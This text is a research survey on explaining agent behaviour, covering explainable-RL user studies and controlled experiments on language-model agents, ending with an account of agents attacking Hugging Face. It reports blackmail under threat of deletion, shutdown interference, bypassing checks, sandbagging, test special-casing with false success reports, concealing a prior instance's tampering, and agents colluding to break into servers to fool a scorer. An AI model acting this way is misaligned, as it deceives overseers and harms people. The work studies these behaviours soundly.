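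StarCraft was also a favourable case. Before testing people, the researchers checked how well their causal models predicted agents' actions in six tasks. The models that used linear regression were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot. People who relied on explanations from the walking robot's model might well have predicted its actions less accurately than people given no explanations.

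### Summaries by video

Video clips can show people what an agent does without a written explanation, but someone has to choose the clips. The HIGHLIGHTS method, by Amir and Amir, chooses moments when the agent's choice of action matters most, measured by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

For the hospital robot, approaching a door with somebody right behind it would score high, because driving on would be much worse than stopping. In a study with three Pac-Man agents, people who saw clips of high-scoring moments judged the agents' relative skill better than people who saw other summaries.

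Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 ways of choosing clips. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. Another saw cars from so far away that it hesitated on the road, and reached level 2.0. The third was penalized so heavily for drowning that it never entered the river, and never got past level 1.

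The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person watched clips chosen by six of the 11 methods, showing all three agents side by side, and judged how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. The researchers converted the three agents' average ratings into proportions, did the same for the agents' real performance, and measured the distance between the two sets of proportions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

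| Clips shown | Error about level reached | Error about need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Least favourable moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half of each | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw only unfavourable moments underestimated the best agent and tended to think all three agents failed equally. Those who saw favourable moments got a fairly good idea of the agents' relative skill but a poor idea of where two of them spent their time. Clips of common situations were perfect for one question and the worst choice for the other. Mixing opposite kinds of clips worked well, but showing one clip of every kind did not, probably because it confused people.

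The choice of clips greatly affected participants' accuracy but hardly changed their confidence. Participants couldn't tell from the clips what was missing. The study compared the selections only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them works better than clips chosen at random.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed people either important or randomly chosen moments from Pac-Man agents' games, with or without saliency maps. People who saw the important moments understood the agents better. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most of the tests.

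### Finding a flawed agent

Saliency maps have done better at exposing a particular flaw. For *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent to play Breakout with extra pixels that hinted at the right move. The agent learned to rely on the hints. When people watched it play, 67.7% said it mainly used the ball to decide. After they watched the same video with saliency maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels, and 58.1% correctly judged that a normal agent had the more robust strategy.

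Everyone saw the plain video first, so some of the improvement may have come from watching twice. The maps were also right about this agent, and Atrey and colleagues warned against taking that for granted. People can also learn what a system responds to without being able to predict what it will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that maps helped people learn some of the features an image classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

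The agent in Anderson and colleagues' study had an unintended flaw. It predicted penalties for harming friends even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed. All eight had seen reward bars, which made the flaw visible, but most participants who saw the bars still missed it.

A more recent study let people actively look for a flaw. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built *ASQ-IT*, a system that finds clips matching a request, such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car and ends in lane 4". They then made a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, when it began trying to crash. Thirteen graduate students tried to work out what triggered the change, eight using ASQ-IT and five watching clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS.

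| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Had the right trigger among their first hypotheses | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Clips watched while testing hypotheses, on average | 30 | 47 |

Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users gave up the correct hypothesis for one that was only partly right. They couldn't ask for the clips that would have tested it, such as one showing the agent in lane 2 with no car below. One said they needed a way to refute the idea, so even 100 more videos wouldn't help. ASQ-IT users could look for such counterexamples and were also more satisfied.

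The groups are too small to settle whether ASQ-IT improves the final answer. If the system made no difference, at least four of the five correct answers would still come from the larger ASQ-IT group about one time in three. The first author also sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud. The groups differed more clearly in how often people revised their hypotheses, which six of the eight ASQ-IT users did, compared with one of the five others. But ASQ-IT only searches existing recordings, so people can't use it to separate two causes that always occur together, like the red paint and signs at the hospital.

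### Trust and satisfaction

To test whether people's trust is calibrated, researchers need agents that deserve different amounts of it. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a test in which Huang and colleagues showed people critical moments from two Pong agents, one trained for much longer than the other. The participants then said whether they trusted each agent and whether they would take over from it in particular situations. Seeing the critical moments led them to trust each agent to an appropriate degree.

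How much to trust an agent depends on the task. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) asked people to compare Pac-Man agents and used the agents' real scores and survival times as the correct answers. An agent that avoided ghosts scored 944 points on average and survived for 6,490 steps, while one that chased them when they turned blue scored 2,036 and survived for 708. People should therefore trust the second agent more to score points and the first more to survive.

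Many studies treat more trust as a success. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) say their visual explanations promote trust and understanding better than text does. One of their test cases was an agent that recommends HIV drugs. If such an agent makes bad recommendations, an explanation that makes people trust the agent more is harmful, even if they like the explanation.

The same problem affects ratings in newer work. For *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated diagrams of the causes behind agents' decisions in particular game situations. On average, they gave the diagrams 4.63 for helping them understand, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.75 for reliability. All the published averages are multiples of one eighth, so there were probably only eight participants. The reliability rating is also about the diagrams, not the agents, and a person can reasonably trust an explanation that shows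 an agent is untrustworthy.

Judgements of helpfulness can be more informative when people can check an explanation against what happened. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants chose the more helpful of two explanations, some written by a language model and others by a human expert. They could see what the agent did afterwards, so they could reject an explanation that sounded good but was wrong. The study still measured preference, because participants didn't have to predict anything.

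### What people infer without an explanation

People form their own explanations of what an agent does before anyone gives them one. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can You See How I Learn?* by showing people videos of agents that were still learning. In their first study, nine people watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Some inferred that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward had no term for safety.

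The second study had 34 online participants and two simulated robots, one that cleaned a room and one that pushed a box of medicine across a table. Participants learned what the rewards were, then watched clips from early, middle and late in training. They judged progress fairly well, including which robot was ahead at each stage. But they described the robots' learning in very human terms, and only eight of their 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned machine-learning mechanisms.

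One participant said that the cleaning robot had learned what furniture is. The robot had learned a table of values for its actions in each situation, with no entry for furniture in general. If somebody moved a vase to a new square, the robot would probably drive into it, but a person who believed the participant would expect the robot to steer around it. The study may have encouraged such answers by asking what goals and knowledge the robots had. But analysts often ask the same questions about agents and could make the same mistake.

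### How a convincing explanation can lower accuracy

Anderson and colleagues' participants seem to have made mistakes because they had too much information to weigh. A simple, persuasive explanation can also do harm by making people stop considering alternatives.

Suppose the hospital opens a new wing with 20 doors that have no signs, and people are standing some way behind each one. The robot doesn't stop at any of them. A nurse who doesn't know what the robot responds to might guess right at about ten. A nurse who believes it stops to keep people safe will expect it to stop every time and be wrong at all 20. This nurse will also be more confident than the one who guessed, because the explanation was right at every door in the old building.

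An explanation is most dangerous when it matches what people already expect, because they have no reason to check it. One ASQ-IT user found part of the trigger, looked for clips that supported this answer, and became more confident without noticing that the answer was incomplete. Researchers can detect this harm only if they test people on cases where the agent might not do what the explanation implies. If they use the situations the explanation was written for, a misleading explanation will appear to work.

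### A fair control group

People learn something about an agent just by watching it, so the control group should see the same agent for the same length of time without the explanation. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) compared people who predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves from saliency maps with people who predicted them from plain screenshots, and found the maps and screenshots equally helpful. Without the screenshots group, the researchers could easily have credited the maps with what people had learned from the game itself.

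In a study of video summaries, a fair control group watches the same number of clips, chosen at random. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used this control and varied whether people saw reward bars. The resulting four groups made it possible to measure what each kind of explanation added. To test understanding, the researchers asked participants to rank the agent's priorities, a task with a correct answer.

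Comparing a new explanation with a poor one proves little. In one comparison condition in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people learned only that the average Q-value was 9.84 if the agent went up and 9.66 if it went down. Few people could make much use of those numbers, so an explanation could do better just by being in plain English. The study, however, measured both prediction and satisfaction in the same people, so researchers can see whether the explanations people like are the ones that help them.

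A stricter control would be an equally fluent explanation of a different agent. If people found it as satisfying as the real one but predicted the original agent's behavior less accurately with it, their satisfaction would reflect the writing and not the content. If their predictions were also just as accurate, they would have learned nothing specific to the original agent from the real explanation.

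### From online participants to expert analysts

Short studies with many participants are good for finding out whether ordinary users can read an explanation and how they misread it. Before the search for the driving agent's flaw, Amitai and colleagues tested ASQ-IT on 40 online participants and analysed the results of 38. On four of six multiple-choice questions, about 90% correctly matched requests to clips or descriptions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or overlooking a condition. A designer can fix the causes of such mistakes, which an expert in a hurry might also make.

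These studies are much weaker evidence of how far an explanation would help an expert. The study of experiential explanations took people about ten minutes, whereas an analyst may spend days on one agent and can read its code, change its surroundings and drop an explanation that fails. Experts might therefore gain less from an explanation, because they could have found the answer themselves, or more, because they understand technical concepts such as Q-values. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between participants' experience of StarCraft and their scores, but people who know the game don't necessarily know how trained agents go wrong.

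Participants' beliefs about the task can also matter. Sequeira and Gervasio called the agents "players" in their instructions so that participants would believe they were watching people. An analyst who knows that the player is a trained agent would probably be quicker to suspect that it avoids the river because of something as odd as a penalty for drowning.

The graduate students who used ASQ-IT worked more like analysts, because they proposed hypotheses and tried to refute them. But they knew that the agent had a fault with a single trigger, and the trigger was a combination of two items on the system's menus. An analyst with a new agent doesn't know whether it has a fault or whether any menu contains the terms needed to describe one. Blind audits, in which expert teams look for goals that others have planted, remove some of that help.

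## Controlled tests of why language-model agents misbehave

A language-model agent's surroundings are mostly text, which makes some experiments easier than they were with game-playing agents. An analyst can change one sentence of the instructions, run the agent a hundred times and count how often it misbehaves.

Many of the behaviours that analysts investigate first appeared in simulations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found leading models taking harmful actions in scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Its researchers think of deployments where a failure would do harm, simulate them, and test models in them with an auditing tool called Petri.

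Such a result leaves the cause open. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that introduces a security hole into important monitoring code. The model may be working against its developers or it may be confused, and which safeguards will help depends on which is true. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the follow-up investigation *model forensics* and takes its two possible verdicts from earlier work by Shah and colleagues. A bad action is *misalignment* if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a *mistake* if the system did harm without realising it.

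The post lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers found innocent explanations. The ten were chosen to make that point, so the list shows that innocent explanations are possible but not how common they are.

### The protocol

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, sets out a two-step protocol and applies it in six environments. In the first step, the investigators read the chain of thought in many transcripts and write down hypotheses about what drives the behaviour. Even an unfaithful chain of thought can be useful, because it only has to suggest hypotheses. In the second step, they change the prompt or the environment so that the hypotheses predict different actions, then compare how often the agent misbehaves.

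An investigation usually begins by removing parts of the set-up to find out which ones affect the behaviour. Later experiments test specific predictions. Because nobody knows the true motive, investigators look for agreement between experiments that would not all go wrong for the same reason.

The choice of environment matters as much as the experiments. The agent should have a legitimate way to do the task, the user's wishes should be clear, and nothing in the prompt should push the agent towards the bad action. The post describes a study by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when faced with deletion. The prompt instructed the model to analyse how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. Most of the blackmail therefore depended on one sentence that few users would write,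 although the remaining 18% still needs an explanation.

### An agent that avoids tedious work

In one of the paper's cases, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to add a type checker to a software library and make it run before every commit. (A type checker looks for mismatched kinds of data, and a commit saves a change to the project's history.) The model then had to commit a small file. The library was already full of type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or violate the prompt by getting round the checker. It got round the checker in 13% of runs.

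In its chain of thought, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. This suggested that it was avoiding effort, but it might also have misunderstood the task and concluded that it should leave the errors alone. The investigators tested both hypotheses:

- If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the investigators removed errors.
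- If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes say that the errors ought to stay when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.

The second result is strong evidence against a misunderstanding. The first is weaker evidence of laziness than it seems, because a library with fewer errors is also easier to repair. A model that tried, failed and gave up would show the same pattern. Testing a library with hundreds of trivial errors would help separate the two explanations, since repairing it would be tedious but not difficult.

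The investigators then tested whether the model was knowingly acting against the user's wishes, in which case they expected it to hide what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would reveal it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors. They concluded that the behavior was real laziness and found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

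They treat the second half of that verdict as tentative. The model might have recognised the test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. For such reasons, they advise analysts to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless there is good reason to think the experiment would have worked.

Taken alone, that advice could protect a hypothesis from any refutation. What makes a failed prediction informative is a positive control, such as running the same review test on a model that other researchers have trained to hide its shortcuts. Suppose the test exposes a misaligned model with probability s and never incriminates an innocent one. If the analyst starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, then after a negative result

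P(misaligned | nothing found) = (1 − s) / (2 − s).

If s = 0.3, a negative result lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%, but if s = 0.95, the probability falls to 5%. We therefore can't tell how strong that evidence is without the control.

### Misread instructions and disguised side effects

Another case concerns *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model DeepSeek R1 was given access to documentation about what would happen if it scored too well in mathematics. The investigators found that R1 often interpreted the documentation as an instruction to underperform. This offers an alternative to the obvious suspicion that a model that does badly after seeing the documentation wants to avoid those consequences. They suggest that the habit comes from training, where a surprising document in the environment is usually there because it matters to the task.

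*Model Incrimination* also reports that reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend) is strategic in the most capable models but not in weaker ones. A correct explanation of why one model cheats may therefore not apply to its successor.

The post also describes a case where an innocent explanation is less certain. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics in general. It had practice problems for checking its progress, and it often put material from them directly into the prompt. It stopped when the surrounding software made it write down after every turn whether it risked doing this. The investigators conclude that the behaviour was poor judgement.

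But the required note both makes the model consider the problem and suggests that somebody is checking. A model that was cheating on purpose might stop because it thought it was being checked. An analyst could test this by requiring a note on something irrelevant after every turn. If that also stopped the behaviour, the apparent oversight would be the likely cause.

The post calls this kind of confounding a *side effect*. It also warns about *incomplete interventions*, in which the analyst removes a factor from one place but leaves traces of it elsewhere. Both are easy to overlook in text. For example, deleting a sentence about an agent's replacement may have the side effect of making the task sound less urgent. The intervention is also incomplete if an email elsewhere in the files still mentions the replacement.

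Changing a test can show when a behaviour occurs before anyone knows why. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and the investigators found the cheating very hard to stop by changing the prompt. Most of it disappeared when the model's opponent was a human. This fits Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda's finding that a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means or as simulations without consequences.

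### The dispute over shutdown

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had earlier taken part in a dispute over a more alarming behaviour that looked like self-preservation. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, reported that language models working on mathematics problems sometimes disabled the mechanism that was about to shut them down. Some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

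Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that the instructions conflicted, because the models had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that the behaviour disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown instruction took priority. Palisade then ran more experiments with clearer instructions, and some models still interfered with the shutdown.

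The reply is good evidence that the conflict was necessary for the behaviour in the set-up that Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied. One clarifying sentence should not remove a strong drive to keep running, but it might remove a weak one. A model could follow clear instructions and still favour its own survival when the instructions leave the choice open. Google DeepMind's team describes the study as an initial attempt at an easier problem than catching a model that is hiding its intentions.

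Palisade's later result shows that ambiguity cannot fully explain why some models kept interfering. It doesn't establish self-preservation either, because a model that puts finishing its task above everything else would behave the same way. An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by replacing the shutdown with an interruption that ends the task but leaves the model running, such as a program that locks the file of problems. If a model interferes only to finish its task, it should disable that program about as often as it disables the shutdown, but if it interferes to avoid being turned off, it should disable the program less often.

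The two sides can both be right about the models they tested, because training differs between models.

### A warning to investors

Other behaviours have several causes at once. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email that pitched a company in Myanmar to investors. The company's legal review revealed that its main client used the product to monitor and target an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs by adding these concerns to the email. DeepSeek v3.2 never did so when given the same task.

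Aditya and Gerson first replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, and Kimi's rate fell to zero. They then made smaller changes to find out what in the situation mattered:

| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The client monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| The review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
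| The review says that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The model learns that a warning would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| Several changes together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical concern about the surveillance had the largest effect, more than twice that of any other single change. But more than half of the warnings remained, so that concern can't be the only cause.

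One cause can hide the effect of another. Moving the company to Sweden made little difference at first. After Aditya and Gerson removed several other reasons for a warning, including a cue that the email misrepresented the business, the same move reduced the rate of warnings from 19% to 3%.

Part of this is what anyone should expect when several reasons can each produce a warning. Suppose the country leads to a warning with probability w, independently of the other reasons. In the stripped-down version,

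1 − (1 − w)(1 − 0.03) = 0.19,

so w is about 0.16. In the original version, where other reasons already produce most of the warnings, removing the country should then lower the rate only from 65% to 58%. The actual figure was 59%. A factor can therefore look unimportant merely because others would have produced the same action.

Independent reasons explain only part of the behavior, however. In a version that kept the misrepresentation cue but removed several other reasons, the same sum predicts a fall from 18% to 2%, but the rate fell only to 13%. The country seems to have mattered less when the model could object to the misrepresentation. An analyst who changes one factor at a time would miss this.

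Changing the recipient had a larger effect than most of the changes to the documents. The model gave a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% of those to new investors and 56% of those to a company that might buy it. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If the model had simply objected to the surveillance, it should have warned all of them at similar rates. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was trying to protect recipients who might lose money.

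The model may instead follow the conventions of each kind of email. People expect messages to investors, but not to landlords, to disclose risks. To distinguish between the explanations, an analyst could give the landlords a large financial stake in the company without changing the purpose of the email.

In one variant, the surveillance helped the government to relocate people and build infrastructure. A general statement that everything was lawful reduced the warnings from 62% to 33%, but a statement that cited specific laws reduced them only to 46%. Aditya and Gerson say they are unsure why.

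### An agent that covered for its earlier self

In a second investigation, Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a simple mathematics test and asked it to report anything suspicious. The files included a note in which a supposed earlier instance of R1 explained that it had made the questions too easy, to prevent an accurate assessment of models for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 answered that it had seen nothing suspicious.

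The natural explanation was that R1 concealed the note because it opposed weapons. But several chains of thought included another argument, that R1 and the note's author were the same model and should act consistently. Aditya and Gerson therefore changed the author to a whistleblowing developer and kept the reason for the tampering. If opposition to weapons was the cause, R1's concealment rate should have stayed about the same, but it fell to 7.4%. Other models' rates fell by half at most.

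They also addressed two simpler explanations. The first is that R1 did not think the question covered the note. But when the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 failed to report it in only 1 of 86 runs. The second is that R1 trusted a note from itself more than one from a developer, but its chains of thought expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in the two versions, 12.2% and 16.6%.

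The experiment makes it very likely that the note's author mattered. The reason is less certain, because the new author was both someone other than R1 and a human rather than an AI. Testing a note from a different AI model would distinguish R1's loyalty to itself from a more general tendency to side with AI systems.

Aditya and Gerson call R1's false answers deception, which many readers will take to imply intent. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a position paper, recommends that researchers define such words by observable criteria and avoid language that implies intent unless they have evidence of the causal mechanism. It also recommends reporting how often the behaviour normally occurs and listing similar behaviour that the definition excludes. The R1 study follows the first recommendation, since it counts "no" answers to a specific question. Changing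 a note can show what causes that answer, but not how the network produces it.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

These experiments also measure how faithfully a model describes its own reasons. In the email study, Aditya and Gerson required Kimi K2.5 to justify its edits in an audit note. The reasons it gave most often were not the ones that mattered most when they changed the situation:

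| Reason | Warnings whose note gave this reason | Fall in the warning rate when the reason was removed or countered |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 11 points |
| Obeying the law | 97% | 9 points |
| Ethical concern | 84% | 30 points |

An analyst who counted how often the model's notes mentioned each reason would have ranked ethical concern last. When Aditya and Gerson made the model rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiments. Asking the model to choose between reasons therefore gave a better answer here than letting it list them all. One weakness of this comparison is that the number of mentions doesn't measure how much weight the model gives a reason.

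To find out whether written reasoning affects what an agent does, analysts can *resample* it. They cut the chain of thought just before a sentence, let the model continue many times, and do the same from just after the sentence. The effect of the sentence is

P(action | text including the sentence) − P(action | text before it).

One of the analyses of R1 used 50 continuations from each point. With that many, chance can easily produce differences of up to about 20 percentage points when the action occurs about half the time. The method is therefore better at finding a few decisive sentences than at measuring small effects.

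Aditya and Gerson also removed sentences about the note's author whenever R1 produced them, and had R1 write something else. The rate of false answers fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so the sentences were part of the cause. But this 14-point drop is much smaller than the 40-point effect of changing the author. The author may affect R1's answer in ways that R1 does not write down, or other sentences may have expressed the same idea.

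The reasons a model writes down can also have almost no effect on what it does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment by Macar and colleagues on the blackmail scenario, in which sentences about self-preservation had a negligible influence on whether the model blackmailed someone. Someone reading the transcripts would probably have named self-preservation as the motive.

Google DeepMind's team points out that a resampled continuation often takes a completely different course, which makes it hard to say what changed. Writing a replacement sentence by hand avoids this problem, but it may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

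An analyst can also trust the text too much in another way, and the same kind of evidence can correct that mistake. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the funding email might be a test, which could have made all the results worthless. But it showed each behaviour at nearly the same rate in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model noticed the setting was artificial but didn't adjust its behaviour. The comparison can't detect suspicions that the model never wrote down.

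Despite these limits, the chain of thought remains the main source of hypotheses. The post illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that correctly answers any yes-or-no question about an agent. An analyst with this monitor would still not know that R1's identity was worth asking about. If future models reason in a form that people cannot read, analysts will need another way to find such questions.

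### Asking models about themselves

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that asking a model how it would behave, though much easier than running a controlled test, gives poor evidence of what an agent built on that model will do. In TrustLLM, a widely cited test that asks such questions, the model reads that it is a babysitter and has to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

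They explain that drawing conclusions about an agent from a questionnaire means assuming that the model's answers carry over when software gives it tools and a stream of information, and that behaviour carries over from one situation to another. They mainly dispute the first assumption. An agent differs from a model answering questions in its inputs, possible actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction by defining agent behaviour as action that unfolds over time and adapts to feedback.

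Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast a questionnaire with the situation an agent might face, using the example of a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, researchers tell the model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent in the same position might receive a long mixture of lunch plans, office jokes and a fire-safety policy, along with a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the email concerns its replacement, and nobody would suggest making a copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young present their case as preliminary and accept that experiments will have to settle it.

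*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models 200 written dilemmas and then coding tasks in which one test contradicted what the code should do. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, and Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one twice. In the coding tasks, Kimi cheated in 83 of 120 runs and Gemini in all 120, by rewriting the solution to pass the contradictory test.

The two models cheated differently. Gemini added a special case for the exact input in the test, kept a correct method for all other inputs and reported success without ever explaining the conflict. Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cases and asked the team to correct the test. A single rate of cheating would not show this difference, which matters for the verdict because a model that reports what it has done is not hiding it from the user.

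The researchers added these two models after registering their study plan, so they use the pooled results that include them only to check their main analysis. The gap between answers and actions is still too large to be chance. It doesn't show that the answers were dishonest, because a written dilemma makes the shortcut look like a moral choice, while in the coding task it may look like what the user asked for.

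Self-reports can still carry information. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could recognise their own harmfulness without seeing examples of it. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful generally, and then trained them back towards good behaviour. The models' ratings of themselves rose and fell with the harmfulness of their outputs, according to *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a post on this work. The rank correlations between the measures ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically.

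Those ratings could help identify models worth investigating, but they don't explain any particular action. The researchers leave open whether the models detect something about themselves or merely learned to play a harmful character that describes itself as harmful.

The wording of a question can also change a self-report. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* points to a result for Kimi K2 Thinking in an environment where a file contained a secret number. The model called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time when asked in the first person, in a continuation of its own run, but never when asked in the third person. The third-person answer suggests that the model could recognise the rule, and the first-person answer looks like a justification after the event. Third-person questions were useful in the type-checker case because they can test whether a model understands what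 it should do, but they can't show why it did something else.

### A shared vocabulary for actions

Analysts have to agree on what an agent did before they can compare explanations of it. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy for this purpose, called Act-ONOMY. It has 10 kinds of action, such as planning, retrieving and evaluating, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories. The researchers built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers, starting from an existing theory of how language agents work and revising the categories as they read.

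To check whether people apply the categories consistently, two of the researchers separately labelled 20 new sentences. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of sentences with the same label and c is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two people scored 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. A language model and one of the people scored 0.74 and 0.71.

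These scores are good, but the test was small. If chance agreement were 15%, agreement on 18 of the 20 sentences would give 0.88 and agreement on 17 would give 0.82, so one sentence makes a noticeable difference. Both people had helped develop the taxonomy and had first discussed its unclear definitions using 30 other sentences, so newcomers would probably agree less often. The sentences came from research papers, whose writers had already decided what the agent was doing, and raw transcripts are messier.

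Gao and colleagues then used a language model to label 100 transcripts from each of three agents. Two of the agents, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, repair software. In SWE-Agent's transcripts, 29.5% of the labelled passages were executing and 15.7% were reasoning. In HyperAgent's, 17.3% were executing and 24.0% were reasoning.

This describes a difference without explaining it. SWE-Agent may have a different workflow, or the sample may have given it different faults to repair, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The labels also depend partly on what the agents wrote about their own work, which may be unfaithful. For example, a passage labelled "planning" may not contain the plan the agent follows.

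The vocabulary becomes useful for explanation when an analyst combines it with an experiment. Giving both agents the same faults would show how much of the difference between them comes from the sample of faults. Running the same language model in each workflow and measuring the shares of reasoning and executing would show how much comes from the workflow.

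## Investigations of real incidents

Analysts of a real incident have to explain behaviour that nobody planned to study, using whatever records exist. They may not be able to run the model at all, whereas in a controlled test they build the situation and can run it again. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to explain why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

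### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to break into a target program through one particular security flaw and retrieve a secret string, the *flag*, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the targets turned out to be impossible to break into that way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to post messages to one another. They sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, many of them about ways to cheat on the benchmark. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which they broke into the company's servers and read private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model called HPIM. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

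### From stolen answers to the scorer

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the *scorer* (the program that would mark their work) operated, and that stealing the benchmark's solutions was at most a secondary aim. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published soon after the attack, had given stealing the solutions as the agents' goal.

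The order of events supports this. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any of their tasks. The main attack on Hugging Face began two days later.

The agents didn't submit their flags and stop, because they thought a correct flag would not be enough. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. Their instructions also warned that unintended approaches would fail. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had.

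The explanation therefore has two parts, a goal (passing the task) and a false belief (that the scorer reads transcripts). An agent with only the goal should submit the right flag once it has it. An agent that also holds the belief should try to learn how the scorer judges transcripts and to make its flag look honestly earned. By 10 July, most of the messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer. The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked.

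To check the motives of individual agents, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. The analysts tagged every motive that each agent expressed:

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
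| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

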